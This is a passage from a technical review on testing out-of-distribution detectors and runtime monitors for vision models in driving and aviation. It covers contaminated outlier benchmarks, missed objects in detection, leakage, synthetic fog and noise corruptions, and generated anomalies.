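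The city, camera position, image shape and labeling rules all changed together, so it is hard to say which change made the results worse. KITTI-360 follows the Cityscapes labeling conventions, and results there held up fairly well. A2D2 also comes from Germany and has a forward-facing camera, but it divides some classes more finely, so a correct answer can count as an error. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for these reasons and suggest training on images from several datasets. They also scaled the thresholds to each image separately, which a moving car could not do, so the table shows the method's best-case performance.

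### Correct answers scored as misses

Contamination harms the scores of good detectors more than those of bad ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a picture from an outlier collection of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. "Pole" is an ImageNet class, and a strong classifier recognized the pole, gave it a high probability and accepted the image. The test counted this as a miss, but it counted a success when a weaker classifier recognized nothing, had low confidence and rejected the image.

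Let p be the share of contaminated images in the outlier set, a the share of those that the detector accepts, and m its miss rate on the real outliers. The test then reports

reported miss rate = p × a + (1 − p) × m

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 images in an outlier test set actually contain familiar objects. Detector A accepts 90% of those and misses 5% of the 600 real outliers, so it accepts 360 + 30 = 390 images and its measured miss rate is 39%. Detector B recognizes fewer of the familiar objects, so it accepts only 40% of the images that contain them, but it misses 15% of the real outliers. It accepts 160 + 90 = 250 images, and its measured miss rate is 25%. B looks safer in this test even though it misses three times as many real outliers as A.

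Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of eleven outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet-1k. The contaminated share ranged from 2.5% in a set of plants to 59.5% in Places, a set of scenes. Some of the contamination came from overlapping classes. Places had a class "hayfield" although ImageNet has "hay", and Species, a set of wildlife photographs, had a large group of fungi although ImageNet has "mushroom". The rest came from objects that happened to be in the picture, such as a plate beside a table knife.

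In Species, 57.0% of the images were contaminated. A perfect detector that accepted 95% of the contaminated images would appear to miss 54% of the outliers. More than 85% of one strong real detector's apparent misses contained a familiar object. Removing the contaminated images lowered FPR95 by about 33 percentage points for a Mahalanobis detector and 26 for the plain confidence score, so the contamination had also hidden part of the difference between the two.

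The replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 outlier classes. Its three creators inspected every image themselves. Since nobody can keep all 1,000 ImageNet classes in mind, they displayed a classifier's top five predictions next to each image as a reminder. They removed any image that showed even part of an object from one of these classes, any doubtful image, and any image in which the outlier itself was missing, such as the photographs of footprints and remains that are common in wildlife collections.

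A clean set with named classes also shows which classes a detector fails on. The best combination on NINCO accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often label as sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which they label as bagels. An average hides these failures. It also doesn't estimate the miss rate in use because, as Bitterwolf and colleagues point out, no one can draw a random sample of the inputs a model might receive.

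### Objects that the model ignores

For models that draw boxes around objects, an OOD detector scores each box, so it cannot score an unfamiliar object if the model draws no box around it.

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) examined the only benchmark they knew of for this task. The benchmark uses models trained either on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes, or on the driving images of BDD100K. Its outlier images come from COCO and OpenImages, two large general photo collections. An outlier image must not contain any object from the model's training classes, so any box the model draws in one is a mistake.

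They found people or parts of people in 106 images and dining tables in 142. Both are Pascal VOC classes, so the rule didn't hold. The tables were missed because the labels named only what was on them, such as spoons, glasses and food. A correct box around a person in one of these images counted as an error that the OOD detector should have flagged.

For many other images, the model made no prediction above its confidence threshold. When the standard model, Faster R-CNN, was trained on driving images, this happened with 59% of the OpenImages outliers and 45% of the COCO outliers. When it was trained on Pascal VOC, the shares were 27% and 36%. Earlier AUROC and FPR95 results on the worst of these splits were therefore computed on only about 40% of its images. Montoya and colleagues show a photograph in which the model misses the camels and draws a box around a car that isn't there. The usual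 metrics measure only whether the out-of-distribution detector flags the false car prediction.

They removed overlapping images in two passes, first automatically by label and then by looking at each remaining picture. For models trained on Pascal VOC, they sorted the outliers into near and far groups. The near group included zebras (close to horses), foxes (dogs) and laptops (televisions). They added more images to both groups after checking those too. For models trained on driving images, they only removed the pictures with people. They call these outliers "farther" because an image-comparison model rated them less similar to the training data than the other two groups. The result is 7,767 images.

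They also added metrics that use the true position of each unfamiliar object. These metrics distinguish three outcomes: the model finds the object and the detector flags it as unfamiliar, the model finds it but the detector accepts it as a familiar class, or no predicted box matches it. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN with GEN, a score computed from the model's output probabilities. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the previous two columns.

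| Outlier split | Images | AUROC | FPR95 | Objects flagged | Taken for familiar | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 1,174 | 0.874 | 44.8% | 26.1% | 14.3% | 59.6% |
| COCO, far | 938 | 0.845 | 55.0% | 11.0% | 8.7% | 80.3% |
| COCO, farther | 1,873 | 0.788 | 62.7% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 95.0% |
| OpenImages, near | 908 | 0.828 | 56.2% | 16.9% | 15.9% | 67.2% |
| OpenImages, far | 1,179 | 0.837 | 52.1% | 6.9% | 5.4% | 87.7% |
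| OpenImages, farther | 1,695 | 0.796 | 58.9% | 3.3% | 0.7% | 96.0% |

Averaged over models, the detectors correctly flagged about 14% of the near objects. On the farther splits, they flagged about 3% when they used the model's outputs and about 9% when they used its internal features. Unlike in image classification, near outliers were easier to find than far ones, probably because the features that lead the model to draw a box around a horse also lead it to draw one around a zebra. However, near outliers were also more likely to be mistaken for familiar objects.

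A system can have a nearly perfect AUROC and still miss most unfamiliar objects. RT-DETR, a newer model, combined with a Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.997 and an FPR95 of 1.1% on the farther OpenImages split, yet it flagged only 14.9% of the unfamiliar objects. A score that works well with one model can also fail with another. GEN was among the best scores with Faster R-CNN, but with RT-DETR trained on Pascal VOC it flagged none of the objects in any split.

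The farther splits use a model with different training data, so the drop from far to farther isn't due to similarity alone. The metrics also assume that every object is labeled, so the test counts a false alarm when a detector flags a real object that nobody labeled. Lowering the model's confidence threshold would produce more boxes and probably find more objects. Still, an object the model ignores counts as an undetected error in a safety budget like the one worked out earlier, and a test that scores only boxes omits it.

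### Outliers hidden in the training data

A withheld class must be absent from all the data used to train the model or fit the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents that used memos as near outliers, even though the model had trained on memos and the familiar documents used to fit its distance-based detector included them. The detector rated the memos as more familiar than the familiar documents in the test, and its AUROC was 0.326, worse than random scoring.

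The corrected protocol is to delete the class from the training data, retrain the model, fit the detector on the remaining classes and only then test it on the deleted class. With this protocol, AUROC on memos rose to 0.911. The AUROC of two ordinary distance scores also rose, from 0.555 to 0.937 and from 0.634 to 0.924. Balachandran repeated the procedure with three other document types and with newsgroup posts, training 35 models in all. Detection of one group of posts, about Mac hardware, stayed close to chance even with the correct protocol, so a poor score alone doesn't prove a leak.

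The paper also offers a check that takes less computation than retraining. The tester trains a simple classifier on labeled examples to separate the supposed outliers from the familiar inputs. This classifier can easily separate a class the model has learned, while an unsupervised detector fitted on that class does not flag it as unusual. If the classifier reaches an AUROC of at least 0.95 and the best ordinary detector stays below 0.65, the tester should suspect a leak.

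In 52 settings, the check detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and gave one false alarm in the 32 clean settings. A direct comparison gives stronger evidence. For the same model and class, the best ordinary detector reached an AUROC of 0.25 to 0.78 when the class was in the fitting data and 0.81 to 1.00 when it was left out. However, all 52 settings come from only four trained models. When Balachandran applied the check to the original memo leak using the model's standard features, it detected the leak in only two of five runs.

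The mistake seems to be rare in the usual benchmarks. The check flagged one of 24 standard pairings of image collections, and that pairing is difficult even without a leak. Teams that build a hard test from their own classes are more likely to make the mistake, because the class that looks most suitable as a near outlier is often one the model already knows.

### Grading by difficulty

The overall miss rate depends on the share of near outliers in the test set, so testers have to grade the outliers by difficulty. But a set that is hard for one model may not be hard for others. ImageNet-O, an earlier attempt at a difficult test, consists of images chosen because they fooled one network, ResNet-50. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested 525 classifiers on it. ResNet-50 came last, and many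 of the others did quite well.

They therefore grade the difficulty of the outliers separately for each model. They start from ImageNet-21k, a much larger relative of ImageNet-1k, and remove the classes that overlap with the familiar ones. These include broader and narrower terms ("bear" when "brown bear" is familiar) and things that usually appear together (a pool table and a pool ball). For each remaining class, they average the model's confidence over 150 images. A high average means that the model tends to mistake the class for a familiar one. They sort the classes by this average, slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list, and choose eleven evenly spaced windows, from easiest to hardest. The test uses 50 other images from each class, so no image is used for both grading and testing.

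Performance fell with every level and was close to chance for all the models at the hardest. The viceroy butterfly, one of the hard classes, differs from the familiar monarch by a black line across the hind wing. Every model classified more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

Results on the hardest level probably look worse than they should. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected a sample of this set and found familiar objects in 38.2% of it, such as oranges in the class "orange tree". A model is naturally confident about a picture with oranges in it, so sorting by confidence pushes contaminated classes toward the hard end. Testers who want to grade outliers this way should clean the images first. Each model also gets its own set of outliers, which helps a team find one system's weak points but makes comparisons between systems harder to interpret.

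Fi-ImageNet-1k, published in September 2026, is both clean and hard. It takes its outliers from ImageNet-1k's own validation images, some of which belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One image labeled "electric ray", for example, shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 images that an earlier relabeling project could not assign to a class. Two annotators examined each image separately, using a language model's description, a reverse image search, the original label and the familiar classes that the image most resembled. A third annotator joined them when they disagreed. They confirmed 655 outliers of 522 kinds, found a familiar object in 962 images and left the remaining 980 undecided.

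They then compared fifteen outlier sets using one classifier, EVA02-L, and the best of 21 detectors on each set. The lowest FPR95 was 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the new set, Fi-ImageNet-1k. The best of the other seven classifiers they tried on the new set did little better, at 64.4%. The AUROC for EVA02-L changed less, falling from 0.967 to 0.842.

This set is hard because its images were collected the same way as the familiar ones, so detectors can't rely much on differences in photographic style, and because people once mistook each image for a familiar class. More than half show a close relative of that class. ImageNet's training images probably contain similar errors, so the models may have learned to accept some of the same objects. The 65% is therefore a miss rate for outliers selected because they are confusing, and a car would presumably encounter outliers that are much easier to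 detect overall. The result does show that a low miss rate on NINCO doesn't extend to the nearest outliers.

Models that compare images with text can detect outliers using a list of names for things outside the familiar classes. The best of these models missed 51% of the outliers when a language model suggested the names, and 6% when given the correct names of the 522 kinds of outlier. The images held enough information to distinguish most of the outliers, but the detector needed their correct names in advance.

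### Independent units and a locked set

The number of images in a test set can give a false impression of precision. Rozumnyi and colleagues note that the standard error of a measured miss rate is at most 1/(2√n) for n independent images. For their 655 images, the 95% margin of error is at most 3.9 percentage points, which is small compared with the differences they report.

The same formula gives a margin of 2.8 points for the 1,203 images of LostAndFound, but those images come from only 13 scenes. A detector that overlooks a crate in one frame will most likely overlook it in the next. If the detector either succeeded on every frame of a scene or failed on every frame, there would be only 13 independent results and the margin would grow to 27 points. The real margin lies between these two figures, and a tester can estimate it from how much the miss rate varies between scenes.

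If a team shuffles video frames and uses half to set the threshold and half to test it, nearly every test frame has a close copy in the other half. All frames from a recording should therefore go in the same half. To support a claim about new cities, the team should also keep all recordings from a city together.

The last step is to restrict developers' access to the test set. LostAndFound and most similar sets were published with all their labels, which lets developers fit their methods to the particular obstacles in them. Chan and colleagues publish their images but keep the labels on a server, where developers submit predictions for scoring. At least three people reviewed each labeled image, and a few extra images with public labels let developers check that their software works. Hiding the labels doesn't hide what is in the images, so developers can still see that they contain sleighs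 and stuffed toys. A carmaker can keep the images private too, by leaving them with a separate test team. Even then, once developers have changed the detector to catch something it missed in those images, the images have become tuning data and the test team needs new ones.

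## Testing with synthetic fog, blur, noise and other corruptions

Photographs of bad weather are scarce. One test set of real fog, Foggy Driving, has only 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). Testers who need thousands often digitally add fog to clear photographs. They can also add blur, sensor noise or excess brightness, and researchers call all of these changes corruptions. The tester already knows what is in each picture and can choose how strong the corruption is.

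### How a corruption test works

The tester takes in-distribution images held out from training and threshold setting, and applies one corruption to all of them at low severity. The tester then counts how often the monitored model errs, how often the detector raises an alarm, and how often the model errs without an alarm. Repeating this at higher severities gives a curve of each count against severity.

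For fog, Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use the standard scattering model:

I(x) = J(x) · t(x) + A · (1 − t(x)), where t(x) = e^(−β·d(x))

J(x) is the color of pixel x in the clear image, I(x) is its color in the foggy one, and A is the color of the fog itself. d(x) is the distance from the camera to whatever the pixel shows, and t(x) is the share of its light that reaches the camera. A larger β means thicker fog. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%, or about 3/β. Fog is officially defined as visibility below 1 km, so β must be at least 0.003 per meter for an image to count as foggy.

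Suppose visibility is 150 m, which makes β 0.02, and a dark car with a brightness of 0.2 is in fog with a brightness of 0.8. At 10 m, 82% of the car's light gets through and its brightness in the image is 0.31. At 100 m, only 14% gets through and the brightness is 0.72, so the car almost disappears.

Gaussian noise is simpler. The tester adds a separate random number to each pixel, and the standard deviation of those numbers sets the severity.

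The table shows invented results for 1,000 images at each of five fog severities.

| Severity (visibility) | Model errors | Alarms | Errors without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (600 m) | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 (300 m) | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| 3 (150 m) | 120 | 40 | 105 |
| 4 (75 m) | 350 | 600 | 90 |
| 5 (40 m) | 700 | 990 | 5 |

From severity 2 to severity 3, the model's errors increase eightfold, but the detector still accepts 96% of the images. If the safety limit is 20 undetected errors per 1,000 images, severities 3 and 4 exceed it because the model fails often and the detector catches too few of the failures. Severity 5, the thickest fog, is much safer because the detector rejects nearly all the images. Testing only at severity 5 would therefore miss the problem. An average would also hide it, since the detector catches 81% of the errors across all five severities but only 12.5% at severity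 3.

### The severity at which an alarm becomes correct

Light fog may be harmless, so the tester has to decide which foggy images the detector should reject. For the invented detector, three reasonable rules give very different results:

- If every foggy image counts as an outlier, the detector catches 33% of them.
- If only images on which the model errs count, it catches 81%.
- If every image counts once the model's error rate at that severity exceeds 5%, it catches 54%.

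The last rule suits a detector that has to recognize dangerous conditions even when the model gets a particular frame right. The tester has to choose the 5% limit before seeing the detector's results, or it becomes another setting to tune. If the ODD sets a minimum visibility, fog that reduces visibility below that minimum is already outside the ODD, so the tester doesn't need another rule to classify it.

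A test report should give fog visibility in meters, because studies use severity names differently. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) defines light fog as β = 0.03, which corresponds to a visibility of about 100 m if β is per meter, as is usual. Mohamed and Huang call fog with a visibility of 150 m moderate, so their moderate fog is thinner than the other study's light fog.

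The labels also need checking when the corruption is severe. Mohamed and Huang kept the original labels on their foggy images. At a visibility of 50 m, a pedestrian 200 m away is still labelled, although practically none of the pedestrian's light reaches the camera. Counting a missed pedestrian at that distance as a model error makes sense if the car should slow down when it can't see far enough, but it is a poor measure of the model's quality.

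### Five corruptions of the runway images

The runway experiment of Dario and colleagues is a full test of this kind. They trained a small object detection model, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways made with Google Earth Studio. The 2,212 test images show 79 other runways. They call the errors a monitor catches its safety gain, those it lets through its residual hazard, and the correct answers it rejects its availability cost. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. On the original images, the monitors gave these results:

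| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| ODD and box | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| OOD and box | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Adding the OOD monitor to the other two reduces hazard by another 2.2 percentage points but rejects correct answers on another 10.8% of images. Judging by clean images alone, a team might reasonably leave it out.

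They then applied five corruptions at three severities to every test image, which gave 33,180 corrupted images. They tested only the other two monitors on these images, because the corruptions don't change the flight data that the ODD monitor reads. In the next table, "hazard" is residual hazard and "cost" is availability cost. The safety gain is the model's error rate minus the hazard.

| Corruption and severity | Model errors | OOD hazard | OOD cost | Box hazard | Box cost | Both: hazard | Both: cost |
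|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 1 | 28.1% | 4.3% | 57.2% | 21.5% | 8.5% | 3.3% | 58.9% |
| Brightness 2 | 45.1% | 0.5% | 53.7% | 32.3% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 53.9% |
| Brightness 3 | 60.5% | 0.0% | 39.5% | 40.1% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 39.5% |
| Defocus blur 1 | 24.6% | 17.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 8.2% | 14.1% | 31.7% |
| Defocus blur 2 | 42.1% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 32.7% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| Defocus blur 3 | 61.6% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 48.6% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 38.4% |
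| Fog 1 | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 12.6% | 35.1% |
| Fog 2 | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 20.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 60.2% |
| Fog 3 | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 67.2% |
| Frosted blur 1 | 27.2% | 22.0% | 14.4% | 22.3% | 9.2% | 18.4% | 21.8% |
| Frosted blur 2 | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% | 27.5% | 21.4% |
| Frosted blur 3 | 40.7% | 12.4% | 43.3% | 32.4% | 10.4% | 10.1% | 46.0% |
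| Gaussian noise 1 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Gaussian noise 2 | 60.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 56.3% | 14.6% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Gaussian noise 3 | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 18.4% |

In five of the fifteen conditions, the OOD monitor rejected every image. No error could get through, so the zeros in the OOD hazard column for those conditions are weak evidence that the monitor works well.

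Frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, is dangerous at severities 1 and 2. The model's error rate rises from 20.2% on the original images to 27.2% and then 38.6%, while the OOD monitor's alarm rate stays at about 19% throughout. The alarm rate doesn't jump until severity 3, when it reaches 72%. Moderate frosting probably distorts the runway's outline but leaves the image properties that the monitor checks within their usual ranges. Even with both monitors running, errors get through on 27.5% of the images at severity 2, compared with 20.2% on the originals with no monitor. The average OOD hazard over the fifteen conditions, 7.5%, obscures this problem.

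The box monitor is least effective in the conditions where the model makes the most errors. Under the strongest noise, the model errs on 81.6% of images, and the monitor catches about one in seventeen of those errors. Dario and colleagues point out that whatever disturbs the model also disturbs this monitor. When noise hides the runway completely, the monitor may have no box to check.

The fog rows should be read differently because the written ODD requires clear daylight without fog. The image data includes no weather information, so the ODD monitor checks only the flight geometry. Under the written ODD, rejecting a foggy image is correct even when the model finds the runway, so the "availability cost" in these rows is required behavior. The shortcoming is that the OOD monitor accepts 60% of the images with light fog.

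All of these are synthetic corruptions of synthetic images. The dataset also contains real footage, but Dario and colleagues left it out because they had trained the model only on synthetic images. The experiment therefore can't show how often either monitor would raise an alarm on images from a real camera.

### Tuning a detector to a chosen corruption

The runway results suggest choosing a detector according to the corruptions it must catch. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) present Monitizer, a free tool for doing this. The user supplies a network and its familiar data, picks one or more kinds of outlier, and sets the minimum share of familiar images that the detector must accept. Monitizer generates the corrupted images, tries different detector settings, tests the best ones on separate images, and reports the results for each kind of outlier.

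Azeem and colleagues compared the AUROC of 19 detectors on a small network that reads handwritten digits, and none was best on every test. GradNorm, which scores an image by the size of the network's gradients, had the highest AUROC on Gaussian noise, 0.89. Its AUROC was 0.00 on digits with inverted colors because it rated nearly every inverted digit as more familiar than the normal ones. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance reached 1.00 on inverted digits but only 0.28 on blurred ones.

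A detector tuned to catch one kind of outlier can miss another. Azeem and colleagues tuned a detector based on Gaussian distributions to catch photographs of objects while accepting at least 70% of normal digits. It flagged 99% of the photographs but only 29% of the noisy digits. It flagged 29% of the normal digits too, so the noise made no difference to its alarm rate. A detection rate for a mild corruption is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate on clean images. The comparison also treats every distorted digit as an outlier, whether or not the network misread it, so the noise may have been harmless.

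The Mahalanobis score's AUROC on inverted digits also depended on the hardware. It was 1.00 on a graphics processor and 0.12 on an ordinary processor. Azeem and colleagues traced the gap to rounding differences of about one millionth, which a later calculation greatly magnified. A team should therefore repeat its tests on the computer that will go into the vehicle.

### Simulated and real weather

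A corruption test is useful for road safety only if the simulated weather affects the system much as real weather would. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked this for models that assign a class to every pixel. They trained the models on Cityscapes and tested each one on Cityscapes images with 15 standard corruptions and on ACDC, a set of real driving images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. They then calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed across models, where a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement:

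| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions. That is fair for a rough ranking of models, but their results for fog and night are a reason not to use the matching corruption as evidence about either condition. Simulated frost, which lays a picture of frost over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. The standard fog corruption spreads a random haze over the image regardless of distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. The brightness corruption makes images lighter, so it is an odd substitute for darkness. The fog and brightness corruptions in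 the runway experiment come from the same standard collection.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detection models on clear daytime images and tested them on ACDC, which contains real images of adverse conditions. The largest drop in detection performance was 62.9%, at night. They attribute the drop solely to the conditions, but the training images came from a different dataset, so differences in camera and location may explain part of it.

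A high correlation would still not show how a detector behaves, because Agnihotri and colleagues tested models without detectors. A detector could recognize simulated fog by a flaw that real fog lacks. Mohamed and Huang found unnatural blue or green tints in earlier fog simulations, and a detector that reacts to odd colors would score well on those images by detecting the tint rather than the fog. Other simulations rely on laser distance measurements, which are unavailable for the sky. One program that fills in the missing distances placed the sky 40 to 50 m away, so fog simulated from those distances would leave the sky much too clear.

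Mohamed and Huang's own method avoids both problems, and people preferred its images to those of an older method in 93% of 440 comparisons. But when Mohamed and Huang trained an object detection model on simulated fog and then fine-tuned it on real fog in the standard way, it did worse than a model trained only on real fog. With a learning rate ten times higher during fine-tuning, it did better than the real-fog model, by at most 0.0117 in average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

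Testers can check whether the severity levels they simulate occur in real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, compares simulated rain and snow with real photographs on a few measures of appearance. Each severity level has to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images on these measures. This rules out unrealistically strong corruptions, but *CrowdCC* notes that it doesn't show whether models rank the same way in real weather as in simulated weather.

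A safety claim still requires some real images. *FogDrive* (2026), which describes a fully simulated driving dataset with three fog densities, recommends validating any result on real measurements. A small set can be enough. The team matches real and simulated fog by visibility and compares the detector's alarm rates. If the rates differ, the simulated curve isn't evidence of how the detector performs in real fog on the road.

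### Combined corruptions and moving pictures

A camera image taken on a wet night may combine darkness, glare and motion blur. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of four corruptions (speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation), each at six levels including "none". This gives 6⁴ = 1,296 settings, only 20 of which apply a single corruption. They ran an image classifier on 10,000 images at every setting, which would hardly be practical with a large model.

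Arif and colleagues built a method that searches for corruption settings that reduce accuracy a lot while changing the images as little as possible. The best trade-offs included combinations of up to four corruptions, so testing each corruption alone would have missed some of them. Depending on the task, the search had to try between 36% and 89% of all settings to find every best trade-off, so it sometimes saved little. They tested models without detectors. For a detector, it would make more sense to search for settings that cause many model errors but few alarms.

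Combined changes can also increase the false alarm rate. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a monitor that predicts robot failures gave false alarms on 8% to 9% of successful runs in simulation, but on 19% to 37% under compound drift. Fog may also coincide with an unfamiliar object. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) tests this combination by adding fog to the LostAndFound obstacle images. Separate tests on fog and on obstacles wouldn't show whether the system still notices a crate in fog.

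Tests on still images don't show how corruptions behave over time. A raindrop stays on the lens for many frames, while a simulation that draws new noise for each frame produces flicker that may be easy to detect. *WATCH* (2025) tests monitors on streams of images and measures how long they take to raise an alarm and how many alarms are unnecessary or missed. It treats the mildest corruption as harmless and the stronger ones as harmful. One established method sometimes raised no alarm, even under severe corruption. However, the streams consist of unrelated small pictures, so they contain no motion. Real sequences are hard to find, and *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) found no existing dataset of consecutive, high-resolution stereo images from a car driving in fog.

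### Detectors trained on the same corruptions

If a developer trains and tests a detector on simulated blur, a good result may show only that the detector recognizes the output of that blur program. If the monitored model was itself trained on corrupted images, a test can no longer count those corruptions as unfamiliar. As Schmidt and colleagues point out, weather that is in the training data is no longer a corner case.

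Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, tested for this kind of memorization. Their monitor predicts when a network has wrongly outlined surgical instruments in a video, using the network's confidence, the outline's shape, its change since the previous frame and the image quality. They trained the monitor on five corruptions and tested it on a sixth, holding out each of the six in turn. The AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.827 when training included all six and 0.753 when it included none. The small drop from 0.827 suggests that the monitor learned more than the individual corruptions. But the six include both Gaussian blur and motion blur, so when one was held out, the monitor had still trained on the other.

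They also tested the monitor on corrupted frames alone, to check that it predicts failures rather than just detecting poor images. The AUROC was 0.946, but this overstates how well it predicts failures. Severe corruption causes more failures, so a monitor can score well by distinguishing severe corruption from mild. The AUROC within a single severity level is a fairer measure, and it ranged from 0.807 to 0.861. Even these figures are uncertain, because the 825 original test frames come from only three operations.

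The same study shows a dangerous band in measured data. With one threshold for all frames, the monitor missed 10% of failures overall, as intended, but 50.5% of those at the mildest severity and only 5.2% at the strongest. Using a separate threshold for each severity brought every miss rate close to 10%, but at the mildest severity it raised false alarms from 12.8% to 58.7% of correctly outlined frames. To choose the right threshold, a monitor in use would also have to estimate how badly smoke or blur has degraded the picture.

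## Testing with generated anomalies

Corrupting an image changes how the whole scene looks, but it doesn't add unexpected objects, such as a sofa on the road. Real pictures of such scenes are scarce. To stage one, a team has to close a road, carry the sofa there, photograph it and label the pictures. Other hazards, such as a deer jumping in front of a moving car, are too dangerous to stage. Developers therefore make artificial outliers to train and test detectors.

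The practice is older than today's image generators. Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, describe two main uses. Developers train a classifier to separate genuine data from artificial outliers, or they use the outliers to choose the settings of a detector that has trained only on genuine data. In the classifier case, the boundary depends on how many outliers the developer makes. With n genuine inputs of density p(x) and m artificial ones of density q(x), an ideal classifier gives an input x this probability of being artificial:

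m·q(x) / (n·p(x) + m·q(x))

If n·p(x) is 30 and m·q(x) is 20 for some input, the probability that the input is an artificial outlier is 0.4, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 accepts it. If the developer doubles the number of artificial outliers, the probability rises to 0.57 and the classifier rejects the input, although the genuine data are the same. Steinbuss and Böhm are surprised that many inventors of generation methods don't discuss how many outliers to generate. In their experiments, the quality of the methods varied widely across datasets, so a generator's success on one kind of data is a poor reason to trust it on another.

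### Pasted objects

The easiest method is to paste cut-out objects into road scenes. For *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), Blum, Sarlin and colleagues took objects from Pascal VOC, a dataset that includes each object's outline, and kept only classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as cows, sofas and boats. They discarded objects that were too small to see or cut off by the edge of the photograph. They gave each remaining object a random size and position, placing mammals more often in the lower half of the picture and birds and airplanes more often in the upper half. They then adjusted the object's appearance to match the Cityscapes camera. The outline also serves as the label, so nobody has to mark the outlier by hand.

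Cityscapes images are public, so a detector could compare each test image with the published original and flag whatever differs. To prevent this, Blum and colleagues added synthetic fog to the familiar parts of some images. They allowed inserted objects to appear in implausible places, such as a cow halfway up a wall, so that nearly every pixel would have a similar chance of being anomalous.

### Rendered aircraft and simulated streets

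To render an object, the developer chooses a pose, distance and lighting for a 3D model, computes a picture of it, and merges the picture with a real photograph. *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* (Blei, Jourdan and Gählert, 2022) applies this method to drones that have to avoid other aircraft. The training data contained 12,247 real objects and, as outliers, 692 renderings of five 3D models. The validation data contained 3,998 familiar objects and 332 renderings of three different 3D models.

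They trained the network to be less confident about the rendered outliers than about familiar aircraft. Low-confidence predictions then count as background, medium-confidence ones as outliers, and high-confidence ones as familiar aircraft. For every ten outliers it flagged correctly, the network mistook an outlier for a familiar aircraft, or the reverse, about eight times, compared with 44 times after ordinary training. One of their measures, the number of correctly flagged outliers divided by the sum of that number and these mistakes, rose from 0.184 to 0.556.

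Keeping the 3D models separate rules out that the network simply memorized five shapes, but it may still have learned to recognize rendered objects, since the outliers in both sets were renderings. Including a few renderings of familiar aircraft in the validation set would have helped settle this.

In a full simulation, the computer draws the street as well as the object, so the light and shadows match. StreetHazards is a test set of this kind. de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* that full simulation needs an accurate 3D model of every object, and that simulated streets look very different from the real ones on which the monitored model trained. A detector may therefore raise an alarm about the street itself. But a simulated car can respond to an alarm, as SMIRK did, which is impossible with still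 pictures.

### Objects from a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network trained to estimate the random noise added to its training pictures (Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues, 2024, *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*). To produce a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step, while a text prompt guides what the picture shows.

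The same process can fill in one region of an existing photograph, which is called inpainting. De Jorge and colleagues use it to insert a sheep, for example, in five steps:

1. A segmentation model that takes text prompts marks the area that matches "the road".
2. A program picks a region of random size and position within that area.
3. Stable Diffusion, an openly available diffusion model, fills the region from the prompt "A good photo of sheep".
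4. The segmentation model looks for a sheep in the new patch. Its outline becomes the label, and if the model finds no sheep, the program discards the image.
5. The program blends the sheep into the original photograph with a soft edge, which undoes most accidental changes to the road around it.

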